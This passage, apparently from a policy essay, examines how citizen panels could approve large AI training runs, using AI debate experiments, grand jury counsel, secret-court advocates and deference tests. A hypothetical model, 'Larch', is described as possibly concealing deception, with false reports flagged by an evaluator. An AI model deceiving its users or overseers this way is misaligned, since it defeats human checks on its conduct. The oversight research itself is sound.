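| Michael and colleagues, human judges | Not compared | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested a wider range of questions with models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They also did better with debate than with no help when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information. Keyholders would be like the judges who could not see the text, since the developer and the evaluators would know things that they did not.

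Debate also seems to help people who arrive with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two opposed models (debate) or to one (consultancy). Their judgements were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate helped people with mainstream views most, but it also moved some sceptics towards the correct answer.

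Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a listener accepts correct advice 95% of the time and rejects wrong advice 55% of the time. With an adviser who is wrong half the time, she would be right in 75% of cases, much like the judges in the table. With an adviser who is wrong only one time in ten, she would be right in 91%, which is better than the people who heard debates. So an honest and competent secretariat might serve keyholders better than two advocates would. But keyholders may not know whether their secretariat is honest and competent, and debate depends much less on that.

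These experiments suggest that rhetorical skill is less of a danger when advisers debate each other. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Michael and colleagues found that 46% of judges' errors in debates came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. When judges heard from a single adviser, 52% of their errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would presumably do better.

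But the judges in these reading experiments could trust the quotations, and the story contained the answer. Keyholders would have no text in which to look up whether Larch will deceive its users. A wide gap in ability would also make a judge's task harder. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight through debate would succeed about 52% of the time when the system was 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a player 400 points weaker than an opponent would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The other three oversight methods they tested succeeded 14% of the time or less.

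Even an honest and capable debater can lose to a long argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran early debate experiments with people, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 steps, each independently 99.9% likely to be sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 37%, but the opponent may be unable to point to a flawed one. A keyholder who expects a good critic to name the mistake will then side with the developer. She would do better to ask how many steps could be wrong without making the conclusion wrong.

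### When one side has the better case

Giving both sides equal time can make a fringe view look like half of expert opinion, which is called false balance. USLAW's *Not So Expert Testimony* describes research in which strong disagreement between two similarly qualified experts gave jurors the impression that the field had no consensus. The psychologist Derek Koehler found in 2016 that this can happen even when people have the true figures. He told participants how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. When he added one comment from each side, they saw less difference between the questions on which economists mostly agreed and those on which they were divided.

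A count of experts on each side would therefore help keyholders less than the joint list of agreed facts, which would stop the advocates from contesting what neither side's engineers doubted. The opposing team could argue that the developer had not shown a run to be safe, without arguing that it was dangerous, just as a defence lawyer does not have to prove who committed the crime. False balance would be less of a problem where experts really are divided, as many are about what a new model will do. If nearly all of them thought one small run harmless, a full adversarial briefing would be expensive and could mislead the panel, so a law might reserve these briefings for larger runs or for cases where the evaluator had raised a doubt.

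Even with equal speaking time, the developer's team would have an advantage, because the developer would have built the model, written the safety case and employed many of the people who understood it. Funding the opposing team could close part of this gap. Larch would use 100,000 chips for four months, which would cost about $580 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A fee of 0.5% would give the opposing team nearly $3 million, enough to hire several specialists and run some tests. The developer's staff would still have already spent months with the model, so the opposing team would need to start work well before the keyholders first met.

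Two well-funded teams can still miss the same flaw. If both learned their methods in the same few laboratories, neither might question a test that everybody in the field used. And if a rival developer supplied the opposing team but used the same unreliable test on its own models, neither side would want to tell the keyholders that the test was unreliable. The condition that Milgrom and Roberts set would then fail, even though the two companies were fierce competitors. Inviting written objections from the public could bring in somebody with a different interest, if enough of the evidence was public.

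### If nobody argues against the run

Opponents may refuse to take part, especially if they think the organisers have already decided. In 2020, South Korea tried to repeat its reactor exercise by consulting citizens on what to do with spent nuclear fuel, but anti-nuclear groups stayed out. The chair of the committee in charge resigned, calling the process a tilted playing field. The government replied that the committee's members were neutral experts and that the matter could not wait, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th*. A panel of 145 local residents then voted on whether to expand fuel storage at the Wolseong plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* reports that 81.4% were in favour and 11% against.

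The residents might have voted the same way after hearing strong opponents, since the plant was running out of storage space. A one-sided result can also go against nuclear power. *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) compares the 2017 exercise with one that Japan held in 2012 without involving stakeholders. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese exercise, but it took place a year after the Fukushima disaster, and its participants were much less representative of the population.

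Most training runs might have no organised opposition to invite. People who would live near a reactor know who they are and can form a group, but the possible harm from a model is spread over millions of people, few of whom will have heard of the application. Developers' employees and investors have much to gain from approval. Volunteers could not be expected to read 450 pages for every application, so somebody would have to pay a team to do it.

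Paying that team for every refusal would give it a strong motive to look for flaws, but also to exaggerate them. A fixed fee would remove the temptation to exaggerate, along with much of the motive to look. As a compromise, the panel could publish the team's claims and later record which ones held up, so that careful critics get more work. The law could also forbid a vote until a competent team had argued against the application, which would give a developer with 100,000 chips waiting a reason to want its opponents well staffed and ready on time.

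## Independent counsel and staff who answer to the keyholders

Two opposed advocates have a motive to expose each other's omissions, but neither works for the keyholders. A keyholder who wonders whether the panel may demand another test, or whether the briefing matches the evaluator's report, needs to ask somebody with no stake in the vote. That could be an independent counsel, who owes a duty only to the keyholders and is not appointed or managed by the developer or the body seeking approval. Hawaii's constitution has required a lawyer of this kind for every grand jury since 1978.

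### Hawaii's grand jury counsel

A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence against a suspect is strong enough to justify a criminal charge, not whether the suspect is guilty. They meet in secret and usually hear only the prosecutor's evidence. If it persuades them, they approve an indictment, which is the formal charge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Grand Jury* recounts that the grand jury became known as both the sword and the shield of justice because it can refuse to indict as well as accuse. Keyholders would be in much the same position as grand jurors, since the party that wants their consent would supply most of what they know.

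In most places the prosecutor also gives grand jurors their legal advice. The National Institute of Justice's *Grand Jury Reform* (1983) cites a study of one Texas county where grand juries spent about five minutes on each case, discussed only a fifth of the cases before voting, and disagreed with the prosecutor's recommendation in 6% of cases. They may have agreed so often because the prosecutors brought strong cases, but five minutes was too little time for the jurors to judge that.

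Delegates to Hawaii's 1978 constitutional convention doubted that a prosecutor who hoped for an indictment should also advise the grand jurors voting on it (Hiraoka 2026, *State of Hawai'i v. Beau Hawkes*). That November, voters ratified the delegates' amendment, which gave grand juries a separate adviser. The adviser must be a licensed lawyer and cannot be a public employee (Hawaii State Legislature 1978, *Grand Jury Counsel*).

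Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Grand Jury* (1980) set out the details. The state's chief justice appoints the counsel and can remove them. They serve for one year, cannot serve two terms in a row, and earn the same daily rate as a part-time judge. Where possible, their term ends at a different time from the grand jury's. A prosecutor who doubts a counsel's impartiality can ask a court to disqualify them, and all conversations between counsel and jurors are recorded word for word.

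A lawyer who cannot be reappointed has little reason to please the prosecutor, the chief justice or the jurors. But counsel lack experience, because they leave just as they have learned the job. Newcomers had no manual, so one former counsel compiled a binder of cases and statutes for them.

### An adviser who waits to be asked

Hawaii's politicians worried from the start that the grand juries' new lawyers would do too much. The governor vetoed a first bill in 1979 because it told them to "advise" the jurors without defining the word. The 1980 law let them answer legal questions but not examine witnesses. Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to the Grand Jury Counsel* (1982) narrowed the job again, limiting counsel to answering legal questions when the jurors asked them. The legislature explained that it had never meant to cause long delays or hamper prosecutors. The bill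 also guaranteed each grand jury "access to" a counsel, who could wait in a nearby building.

Independent counsel who only answer questions can't help keyholders who don't know what to ask. The Larch keyholders didn't know that their briefing left out the evaluator's doubt about concealment. Suppose a secretariat leaves something important out of one briefing in five, and counsel would catch three in four of these omissions by comparing the briefing with the original documents. If counsel checks every briefing, 5% reach the panel with an important omission. If counsel checks only what members ask about, and they ask about the missing point one time in ten, the figure is 18.5%, compared with 20% with no counsel at all.

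Even when people have a question, they tend to ask whoever is in the room. Some of the states that the National Institute of Justice examined had made a judge the grand jury's legal adviser but had set up no procedure for consulting one, and jurors still got nearly all their advice from the prosecutor. The institute noted two objections to creating a special adviser instead. Jurors might have too few questions to keep one busy, and the adviser might grow too close to them to stay objective. The first objection would not apply to a keyholders' counsel who checked documents, since that would be plenty of work, but the second still might.

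### When counsel makes the mistake

In April 2007, a grand jury in Honolulu heard evidence about the killing of a young woman in 1999. The jurors wanted to know when the police had first suspected Darnell Griffin, and why nobody had tested the DNA evidence at the time. The detective who could have told them was giving evidence, but the prosecutor called in the grand jury counsel to answer. *State of Hawai'i v. Darnell Griffin* (Fujise, 2011) reproduces the exchange. Counsel, who knew about the case only from a newspaper, guessed that the police might not have had the DNA information until later. But doctors had taken swabs in 1999, and nobody had tested them before the detective took over the case in 2004.

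The jurors then questioned the detective, who said that a database had matched Griffin's DNA, and they indicted him. The courts let the indictment stand. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's notes on the case, at least one juror already knew about the newspaper story, and counsel had made clear that some of the remarks were not facts about Griffin. The result seems fair, but the jurors had asked a good question about the police investigation, and the person in the process they had most reason to trust answered with a guess. A keyholder who asked counsel whether Larch knew that its reports were false could easily get a guess too. Counsel would do better to name the person who ran the trials and make sure that the panel could question them.

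Hiraoka's opinion of August 2026 concerns an indictment that a Maui judge dismissed in December 2024 because of misconduct by the grand jury's counsel. The indictment charged Beau Hawkes with assault and threatening. The opinion does not describe what counsel did, and "misconduct" legally includes harmless and unintentional errors, but the prosecution did not dispute it. Hawkes argued that the judge should at least have considered barring the prosecutors from charging him again. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the law allows only a dismissal that leaves them free to do so. Counsel's mistakes are not the prosecutor's fault, and bad legal advice can hurt either side.

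The test for dismissal is whether counsel's conduct tended to make the jurors act differently from how reasonable jurors would have acted on fairly presented evidence. If someone discovers the problem while the grand jury is still sitting, a judge can have the jurors told the correct law and let them continue.

Keyholders would need both remedies, and a new vote would be the natural equivalent of a new indictment. But a new vote is little use if the model already exists. The Larch run would last four months, and an appeal could easily take longer. A delay of perhaps a week between the vote and the official's signature would give somebody time to read the transcript of counsel's advice. The same review should cover refusals, because a developer could lose a run to bad advice just as a prosecutor can lose an indictment.

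### What difference the lawyer makes

No published study appears to compare Hawaii's indictments before and after 1980, or with those of similar states. The best evidence is a small survey of former counsel by Hoffmeister (2008), in *The Grand Jury Legal Advisor*. One counsel reported that jurors asked an average of two questions a session, and another reported about five. A third said sessions covered about eight cases, so jurors may have asked about only one case in every two to four. All the respondents thought they had helped, but most people would say that about their own job.

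Two of the counsel helped in ways other than answering questions. One found that being in the room improved the prosecutor's questions and the police witnesses' answers. Another told a prosecutor to stop giving jurors extra information after they voted to indict. That information confirmed that they had been right and taught them to expect the same reassurance next time. Hoffmeister wants federal grand juries to have counsel too, and would have those counsel attend every session and correct clear misstatements of the law without being asked.

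Independent counsel could make a real difference even if grand juries went on approving nearly every case. One former counsel said that most cases still ended in an indictment, but thought the system was a sufficient check because prosecutors would not bring a case unless they were fairly sure of their evidence. A better measure than the number of indictments would be how many of them later failed for lack of evidence. For keyholders, the equivalent would be whether applications became more candid once developers knew that counsel would read them.

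Critics have also warned that jurors might come to depend on the new lawyer instead of the prosecutor. Hoffmeister replies that the prosecutor would still counterbalance the lawyer, and that jurors in ordinary trials defer to judges without much harm because a judge has no stake in the verdict. But an adviser with no stake can still be wrong, as the lawyers hired by Michigan's redistricting commission were.

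American military justice had another safeguard in the period Hoffmeister describes. An investigating officer, often not a lawyer, decided whether to recommend a serious case for trial and had to take legal advice from a neutral lawyer. If the officer discussed the charges privately with one side, the courts presumed harm unless someone showed otherwise. In one case they threw out the verdict and sentence because the officer had talked repeatedly with the prosecution. Keyholders could apply the same presumption to private conversations between their staff and the developer, so that a losing party would not have to prove what was said.

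### Secret hearings in the United States

Judges who hear only one side can be misled too. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to decide whether the government may monitor people it suspects of acting for foreign powers. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. The suspects do not know about the hearings, so the judges depend on government lawyers to disclose facts that weaken their own case.

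In 2016 and 2017, four different judges of this court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the judges that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy, without disclosing that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of them. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency.

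Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds. Four judges gave Page little more protection than one would have, because they all relied on the same FBI team for the facts.

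Congress had already provided for outside advocates in 2015. The court keeps a pool of at least five people who can be cleared to see secret material. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. The advocate sees the application and anything else the court thinks relevant, and can consult others in the pool if the court agrees. Nobody in this process speaks to the suspect, because the suspect must not find out about the application.

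No outside advocate took part in the Page applications. The duty to appoint one depends on new questions of law, and the problem with these applications was missing facts. A sceptical reader might have asked whether anyone had interviewed Steele's source, and the FBI would have found it harder to keep quiet after a direct question. But an advocate who saw only the applications could not have known about the agency contact, because the FBI had left it out.

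Horowitz's office then checked 29 other applications against the files that were supposed to support them. In every case, either the file was missing or it did not fully support what the FBI had told the court. Nearly all of the errors were minor, but this kind of check would have uncovered the gap in the Larch briefing. It requires patience and access to the originals more than legal skill.

The advocates' role has since narrowed in some respects. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress in January 2026 that the court still heard only from the government in too many cases. Goitein (2026) added that a 2024 law had restricted the issues advocates may address and tilted their selection towards former officials. In 2020 the Senate had voted 77 to 19 to expand the role, including in cases that touch political campaigns, but the bill never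 became law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* reports that Title VII of the surveillance law lapsed on 12 June 2026. That repeal did not cover Title I, which contains the provision for outside advocates.

One good feature is that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report each year how many advocates the court appointed, who they were, and how often the court found that an appointment was not appropriate. If officials could decide whether a keyholder panel got its own counsel, a similar count would show how often they refused. Automatic appointment would be safer still, either for runs above a certain size or whenever the evaluator had recorded a doubt.

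### Special advocates in Britain

British special advocates work for one side of a case, unlike the American advocates, who assist the court. Parliament created them in 1997 for immigration appeals that involve national security, and extended their use to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The government can ask to present secret evidence in a closed session, which excludes the other party and its own lawyers. A government law officer, usually the Attorney General, then appoints a security-cleared barrister to represent the excluded party's interests.

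The special advocate can talk freely with the excluded party until the advocate receives the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party, and the government can see the request and oppose it. The party may still write to the advocate, who can do little more than acknowledge the letter. In the closed session, the advocate can argue that some of the evidence should be made public, challenge the government's witnesses and point out weaknesses that nobody has asked about.

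The ban on talking causes most of the harm. If a secret report says a man was at a meeting in Leeds on a certain Tuesday, he may be able to prove that he was in hospital. But his advocate, who has read the report, can't ask him where he was, and he doesn't know that it matters. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects living under restrictions without trial must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. That solved part of the problem, but in 2011 dozens of special advocates told the government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair, even with their help. Their view deserves some weight because they were criticising a system that gave them work.

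Counsel for a keyholder panel would face the same difficulty with the confidential Larch annex. All 11 false reports might have come from trials that used the same testing software, with a known bug that an outside engineer would recognise. A lawyer bound to secrecy could not ask her about it, and might not realise there was anything to ask. Several specialists could be cleared and allowed to consult one another, as the American advocates can. If counsel needed to ask someone outside the group a question, a judge, rather than the developer, could give final approval to its wording.

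A British special advocate argues before a judge who also sees the secret evidence. But if the keyholders could not see the annex, their counsel might know a good reason to refuse the run and be forbidden to tell them. The simplest rule would require the developer either to show the keyholders the material or to give up any argument that depends on it. British judges can already make the government face a similar choice in closed cases.

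### Panels that choose their own questions and witnesses

Counsel can check what the staff have written, but the staff would still choose the subjects and the speakers. The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s to assess new technology, gave citizens part of that choice. It held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming.

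A typical conference had about 14 lay members. They spent two weekends reading introductory material and writing the questions they wanted answered. They helped choose the experts from a list the organisers had prepared, and could ask for kinds of expertise that were missing from it. The experts then answered the members' questions at a public meeting over several days. The members wrote the final report themselves, and the experts could correct factual mistakes in it but not change its conclusions.

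This would have helped the Larch keyholders who wanted to hear more about honesty, because the members rather than the secretariat would have decided which questions came first and looked for a witness to answer them. The public meeting would also have let outside specialists notice a poor answer, at least where no secrets were involved.

The organisers still had a good deal of influence, since they wrote or commissioned the introduction and drew up the list of experts. People new to a subject tend to ask about what the introduction mentioned. A second round of questions, after the members had heard some of the answers, would make them less dependent on the introduction. The panels were also much smaller than a group of 60, which made it easier to write a report together but harder to represent the population.

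The main demand on keyholders would be time. Two extra weekends for 60 people come to 240 person-days, or $48,000 at $200 a day. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The panel should therefore write its questions before the developer rents the chips, so that the extra weekends don't leave them idle.

### Organisers at arm's length

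A panel can choose its own witnesses and still depend on an organiser who wants a particular result. To guard against this, the OECD's 2020 good practice principles give an arm's-length team the final say on the process. They also say that a board whose members hold differing views should monitor the process in some contexts, and that participants should be able to question speakers, including some they have chosen.

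DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly* (2023) divides the work according to these principles. A project team from both the commissioning authority and an independent operator plans the assembly, and the operator runs it. A content group of four to eight people with different perspectives decides what information the members need and lists the experts who will speak. An oversight group, ideally from a university or another trusted organisation, approves the list and can intervene if the members and the authority come into conflict.

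This would make it hard for one official to steer a panel, since the briefing would pass through several groups. A content group that included the Larch evaluator might have insisted on keeping the remark about concealment. But the project team puts together both the content group and the oversight group, so the commissioning authority helps choose the people who are meant to check it. The oversight group meets only two or three times, and approves the speakers a month or two before the assembly begins. The citizens have no part in drawing up the list of speakers, though they have the most reason to complain if it is one-sided.

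Operators also have their own interests. A firm that runs assemblies wants the next contract, and the authority that awards it may hold a difficult panel against the firm. Irish civil servants had a reasonable case for doing the work in-house, but officials also have careers to protect. One remedy would be to let members of earlier keyholder panels choose the operator. They would know which staff had helped them and which had rushed them, and none of their own decisions would depend on who was chosen.

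### A separate body to watch the staff

Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, proposed a more thorough separation in a 2013 article on how ancient Athens divided power among citizens chosen by lot. His scheme divides the work among several bodies chosen by lot. One sets the agenda, others draft and review proposals, and a short-lived jury hears arguments on the resulting proposal and votes on it by secret ballot. Another body makes the rules, and an oversight council handles complaints and monitors the staff and the fairness of the process.

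For training runs, this could mean that one group of citizens held the key while a separate citizens' council hired, assessed and dismissed the secretariat. If the keyholders could dismiss their own staff, they would be reluctant to do so in the middle of a difficult decision, because they would lose the only staff who understood the case. Staff whose jobs depended on the keyholders might also tell them what they wanted to hear. The council would have neither problem, because it would not need the secretariat's help with Larch and would have no vote on it for the staff to influence.

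Part of this already exists in the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn from people who have served on earlier assemblies, sets the topics for new ones. The example shows that such a council can work, but the system is advisory and serves a community of about 80,000 people, so it is not evidence of how a council would cope with a wealthy developer.

The oversight council would need its own staff, and someone would have to oversee them too. The council could also miss the most serious failures if it waited for complaints, because people can't complain about omissions they don't know about. Random audits would be more useful. If a secretariat left something important out of one briefing in five, a careful audit of ten briefings would have an 89% chance of finding at least one such omission, and an audit of three would have a 49% chance. Because there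 are only a handful of very large runs each year, the council should probably audit every briefing before the vote.

### How the designs compare

The last two rows of the table describe how the designs would work for keyholders, because organisers' contracts vary and nobody has built Bouricius's system.

| Adviser or staff | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Access to evidence | Can raise issues unasked? |
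|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's grand jury counsel | Chief justice | Chief justice; a court can disqualify | May attend the hearing, with no right to the prosecutor's files | No, and may answer only on law |
| US surveillance-court advocate | The court, from its own pool | The court | The application and whatever the court thinks relevant | Within limits, which a 2024 law tightened |
| UK special advocate | Government law officer | Not the party represented | The government's secret case, and secret material that helps the other side | Yes, in the closed session |
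| Experts at a Danish consensus conference | Organisers, with the lay panel's help | Organisers | Their own knowledge and published work | Partly, since the panel sets the questions |
| Arm's-length organiser | Commissioning authority | Commissioning authority | What the authority and the content group supply | Yes, through the briefing and the list of speakers |
| Secretariat under a separate citizens' council | The council | The council | Everything the developer must hand over | Yes |

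Hawaii's counsel has the most protection from outside pressure but the least power to find anything out. Britain's special advocates can see and say much more, but they are appointed by a member of the government. A keyholder panel's counsel could have both the protection and the access. The chief justice would appoint counsel for a single fixed term, and counsel would have the right to read every document the secretariat had read, attend every session and speak without being asked. The panel could ask a judge to remove a bad counsel but could not remove one itself, so counsel would be free to tell the members that they were about to make a mistake.

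In the Larch case, such a counsel would have needed about a day to compare the 30-page briefing with the evaluator's 50 pages. After finding the remark that the briefing left out, counsel should give the keyholders the evaluator's own words and let the evaluator explain them. If counsel also said how to vote, the panel would be in the same position as Michigan's commission, with a trusted adviser to follow and nobody to check the advice.

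## How to tell deference from agreement

Suppose a keyholder panel approves its first 20 applications, each time on the secretariat's recommendation. Critics would call the panel a rubber stamp, and the staff would reply that all 20 runs deserved approval. The record does little to settle the dispute. If 5% of applications are unsound, a panel that never made a mistake would still approve 20 in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, while a rubber stamp would always do so. The record is therefore only 2.8 times as likely to come from a rubber stamp as from a perfect panel, and an observer who began at even odds should now be about 74% sure that the panel is a rubber stamp. For the record to be 20 times as likely to come from a rubber stamp, the panel would have to approve 59 applications in a row, which would take about ten years at six large runs a year.

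An observer learns even less from the record if developers withdraw or repair weak applications before the vote. If that leaves only 1% of applications unsound, a perfect panel approves 20 in a row 82% of the time, and an observer would need 299 approvals in a row for the same level of evidence. Such a panel might never refuse an application and still do most of its good by making developers more careful.

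Refusals alone are weak evidence that a panel is independent, because a panel that refuses whenever its staff advise it to may be just as deferential as one that always approves. A vote against the staff's advice is stronger evidence, though a single one shows only that the panel doesn't always follow advice.

### Britain's double lock

British judges give a second approval to thousands of surveillance requests a year. For the most intrusive powers, a minister and then a judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve a warrant. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) calls this the "double lock". The judges are in a similar position to keyholders who receive an application after the regulator has signed it.

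In 2024 the judges refused 13 applications, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which supports the judges and inspects how public bodies use the powers. The report's figures add up to about 7,200 decisions, including some on police requests that no minister had signed, so the judges refused about 0.18%. If they never refuse a sound request, that percentage is the share of requests that are unsound multiplied by the share of those that the judges catch. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that few requests are unsound or that the judges miss most of the unsound ones.

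| Unsound requests, if they make up | Number in 2024 | Share the judges caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% of the total | 13 | 100% |
| 1% of the total | 72 | 18% |
| 5% of the total | 361 | 4% |

IPCO's own explanation is close to the top row. Its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) attributes the small number of refusals to careful preparation by applicants and rigorous judges. The 2024 figures give this some support. The judges asked the applicant for more information in 93 cases, about seven times as many as they refused, and approved most of these after an explanation or a revision. But IPCO is assessing its own work, and 93 queries in 7,200 decisions is only 1.3%.

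Weak requests are easier to spot when someone counts how many are sent back to the applicant. IPCO's staff, not the judges, decide most police requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom but not what they said. In 2025 public bodies submitted 349,097 applications and the staff authorised 316,961, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The gap of about 9% is not a refusal rate, because it probably includes applications that the staff sent back for more work. A keyholder panel could publish a log of every application that a developer withdrew or changed, and why.

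Civil liberties groups such as Liberty called the double lock a rubber stamp while Parliament was still debating it, because the judges would apply the principles of judicial review. Under those principles, a court traditionally asks whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the official was right. In 2018 the commissioner's office replied that the judges would go beyond asking whether the minister had been reasonable, because that test alone would not provide an independent safeguard. This answers the legal objection, but each judge still knows that a minister has already approved the warrant.

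The judges also depend on the government for money and documents. The Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants, gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024. These facts don't show that any judge deferred, but they are reasons not to accept the top row of the table without checking it.

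Three of the 13 refusals concerned requests to keep material covered by lawyer–client confidentiality. The judges refused about 2% of those requests, more than ten times their overall rate. They may be more willing to overrule officials on a subject they know well, or these requests may be harder to justify.

IPCO could test for deference by hiding the minister's decision from the judge in a random sample of cases. If judges refused 3% of requests with the decision hidden and 0.2% with it visible, deference would explain the difference, and a few hundred requests of each kind would be enough to detect it. The law has the judge review a decision the minister has already made, so IPCO would need either to get the law changed or to run the experiment on old files.

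Changes from year to year are no easier to interpret. In Australia, judges and other issuing authorities refused 12 applications for surveillance device warrants in 2023–24 and none in 2024–25, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* annual report. Over the same period, the number of warrants they issued rose from 636 to 743. At the 2023–24 rate, they would have refused about 14 applications in the second year, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop unless the original 12 came from one or two investigations. The police may have learned what to leave out of their applications, or the authorities may have stopped objecting.

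Counting the harm that follows approvals has a different weakness, because it mixes the reader's mistakes with mistakes in the papers. Smith (2014), in *The other side of communications data*, keeps a running count of errors that led to harm as serious as a search of an innocent person's home or a wrongful arrest. It had reached 89 by the end of 2025. Approval rates don't reveal these errors, but even the most independent reader would miss many of them. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, describes how faulty intelligence from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, caused officers to stop five people at ports or airports. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. People who know the truth can also mislead judges. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* found that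 others in the security service MI5 let a colleague's false account persist, and that the account then featured in three sets of legal proceedings.

### What agreement looks like without deference

An approval rate is more informative when someone else has judged the same cases independently. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges what verdict they would have given in 3,576 criminal trials decided by juries. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened. Jurors do not normally learn which verdict the judge favours, so they had little opportunity to defer to it.

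Part of that 78% agreement between judges and juries would have occurred by chance, because both usually convicted. Juries acquitted in 33% of the trials, and judges would have acquitted in 17%. If they had reached verdicts at those rates without regard to the evidence, they would still have agreed 61% of the time. A keyholder panel and staff who both approved most applications would also agree often, even if neither had read them.

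In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials in four American cities and counties, and found nearly the same rate of agreement. They also asked judges and jurors how strong and how complex the evidence was. Complexity explained little of the disagreement, but juries seemed to want stronger evidence than judges did before they would convict. Keyholders who likewise disagreed with their staff because they wanted more proof of safety would be doing what supporters of citizen panels hope for.

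Lay people change far fewer results when they deliberate with a professional. In German mixed courts, lay judges decide the verdict and sentence together with one or more professional judges, who know the law and have usually read the file. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel estimated in 1972 that the lay judges changed the verdict in about 1.4% of cases and the sentence in about 6%. German courts also tried people who had confessed, which made agreement on guilt easier than in the American trials. A professional judge might also soften a proposal to satisfy the lay members, and that influence would be hard to count. Even so, 1.4% is far below 22%, and the gap is a reason to keep the secretariat out of the room while keyholders deliberate. The higher figure for sentences fits the idea that lay people defer less on questions of value.

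Keyholders could get a benchmark like Kalven and Zeisel's by asking a few outside specialists to judge each application and keeping their answers sealed until after the vote. The informative cases would be those in which the specialists disagreed with the staff. A panel equally likely to side with either group would have a 1 in 32 chance of siding with the staff in five such cases out of five. But at six applications a year, with a disagreement over one in five, collecting five cases would take about four years. The staff might also be better judges than the specialists, in which case a panel that weighed the evidence well would side with the staff too.

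### Parallel panels

The most direct test of deference is to have two randomly chosen panels read the same papers and hear the same witnesses, but receive opposite recommendations. British Columbia and Ontario provided a rough comparison by accident, but their assemblies differed in much more than their staff. Giving each panel a different briefer, free to choose the material and arguments, would show how much the choice of briefer matters, but not how much of the difference was due to deference.

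Two panels of 60 would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the Larch example, where 20 votes depended on the staff's advice, provided members voted privately before talking to one another. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points, say 65% against 55%, would take about 370 people per panel by the usual statistical standards.

Once the members have talked, their votes are no longer independent evidence, because one persuasive person can sway a whole panel. Even a slight tendency for members of the same panel to vote alike (a correlation of 0.05) would raise the number needed about fourfold, to some 25 panels of 60 on each side. That would be too expensive to do for every application, but a government could do it once, with volunteers and an old application, before giving anyone a key.

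Volunteers with nothing at stake may read less carefully than real keyholders and defer more. The organisers should choose a borderline application. If the answer were obvious, the test would miss deference, because a recommendation to refuse a plainly harmless run would look like a mistake. Someone outside the secretariat should write both recommendations, because a secretariat that wanted to look uninfluential could write them so weakly that nobody followed either.

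### Votes before and after the recommendation

Keyholders can run a simpler test during a real decision. They would study the evidence, vote in secret, read the staff's recommendation without its reasons, and vote again. Since the recommendation would contain no new argument, a shift towards it would suggest deference. If 12 of 60 members changed their vote, and moves in either direction were equally likely, the chance that at least 11 of them would move towards the staff's position would be about one in 300. The staff could then give their reasons before a final vote, which would show how many members changed their vote because of an argument.

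Some people would change their minds overnight even without hearing the recommendation. To allow for this, the organisers could give the recommendation to a random half of the panel before the second vote and to the other half afterwards. If 20% of those who had heard it moved towards it and 5% of the others did, the organisers would need about 75 people in each half to be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance, so they would have to combine the results of three panels.

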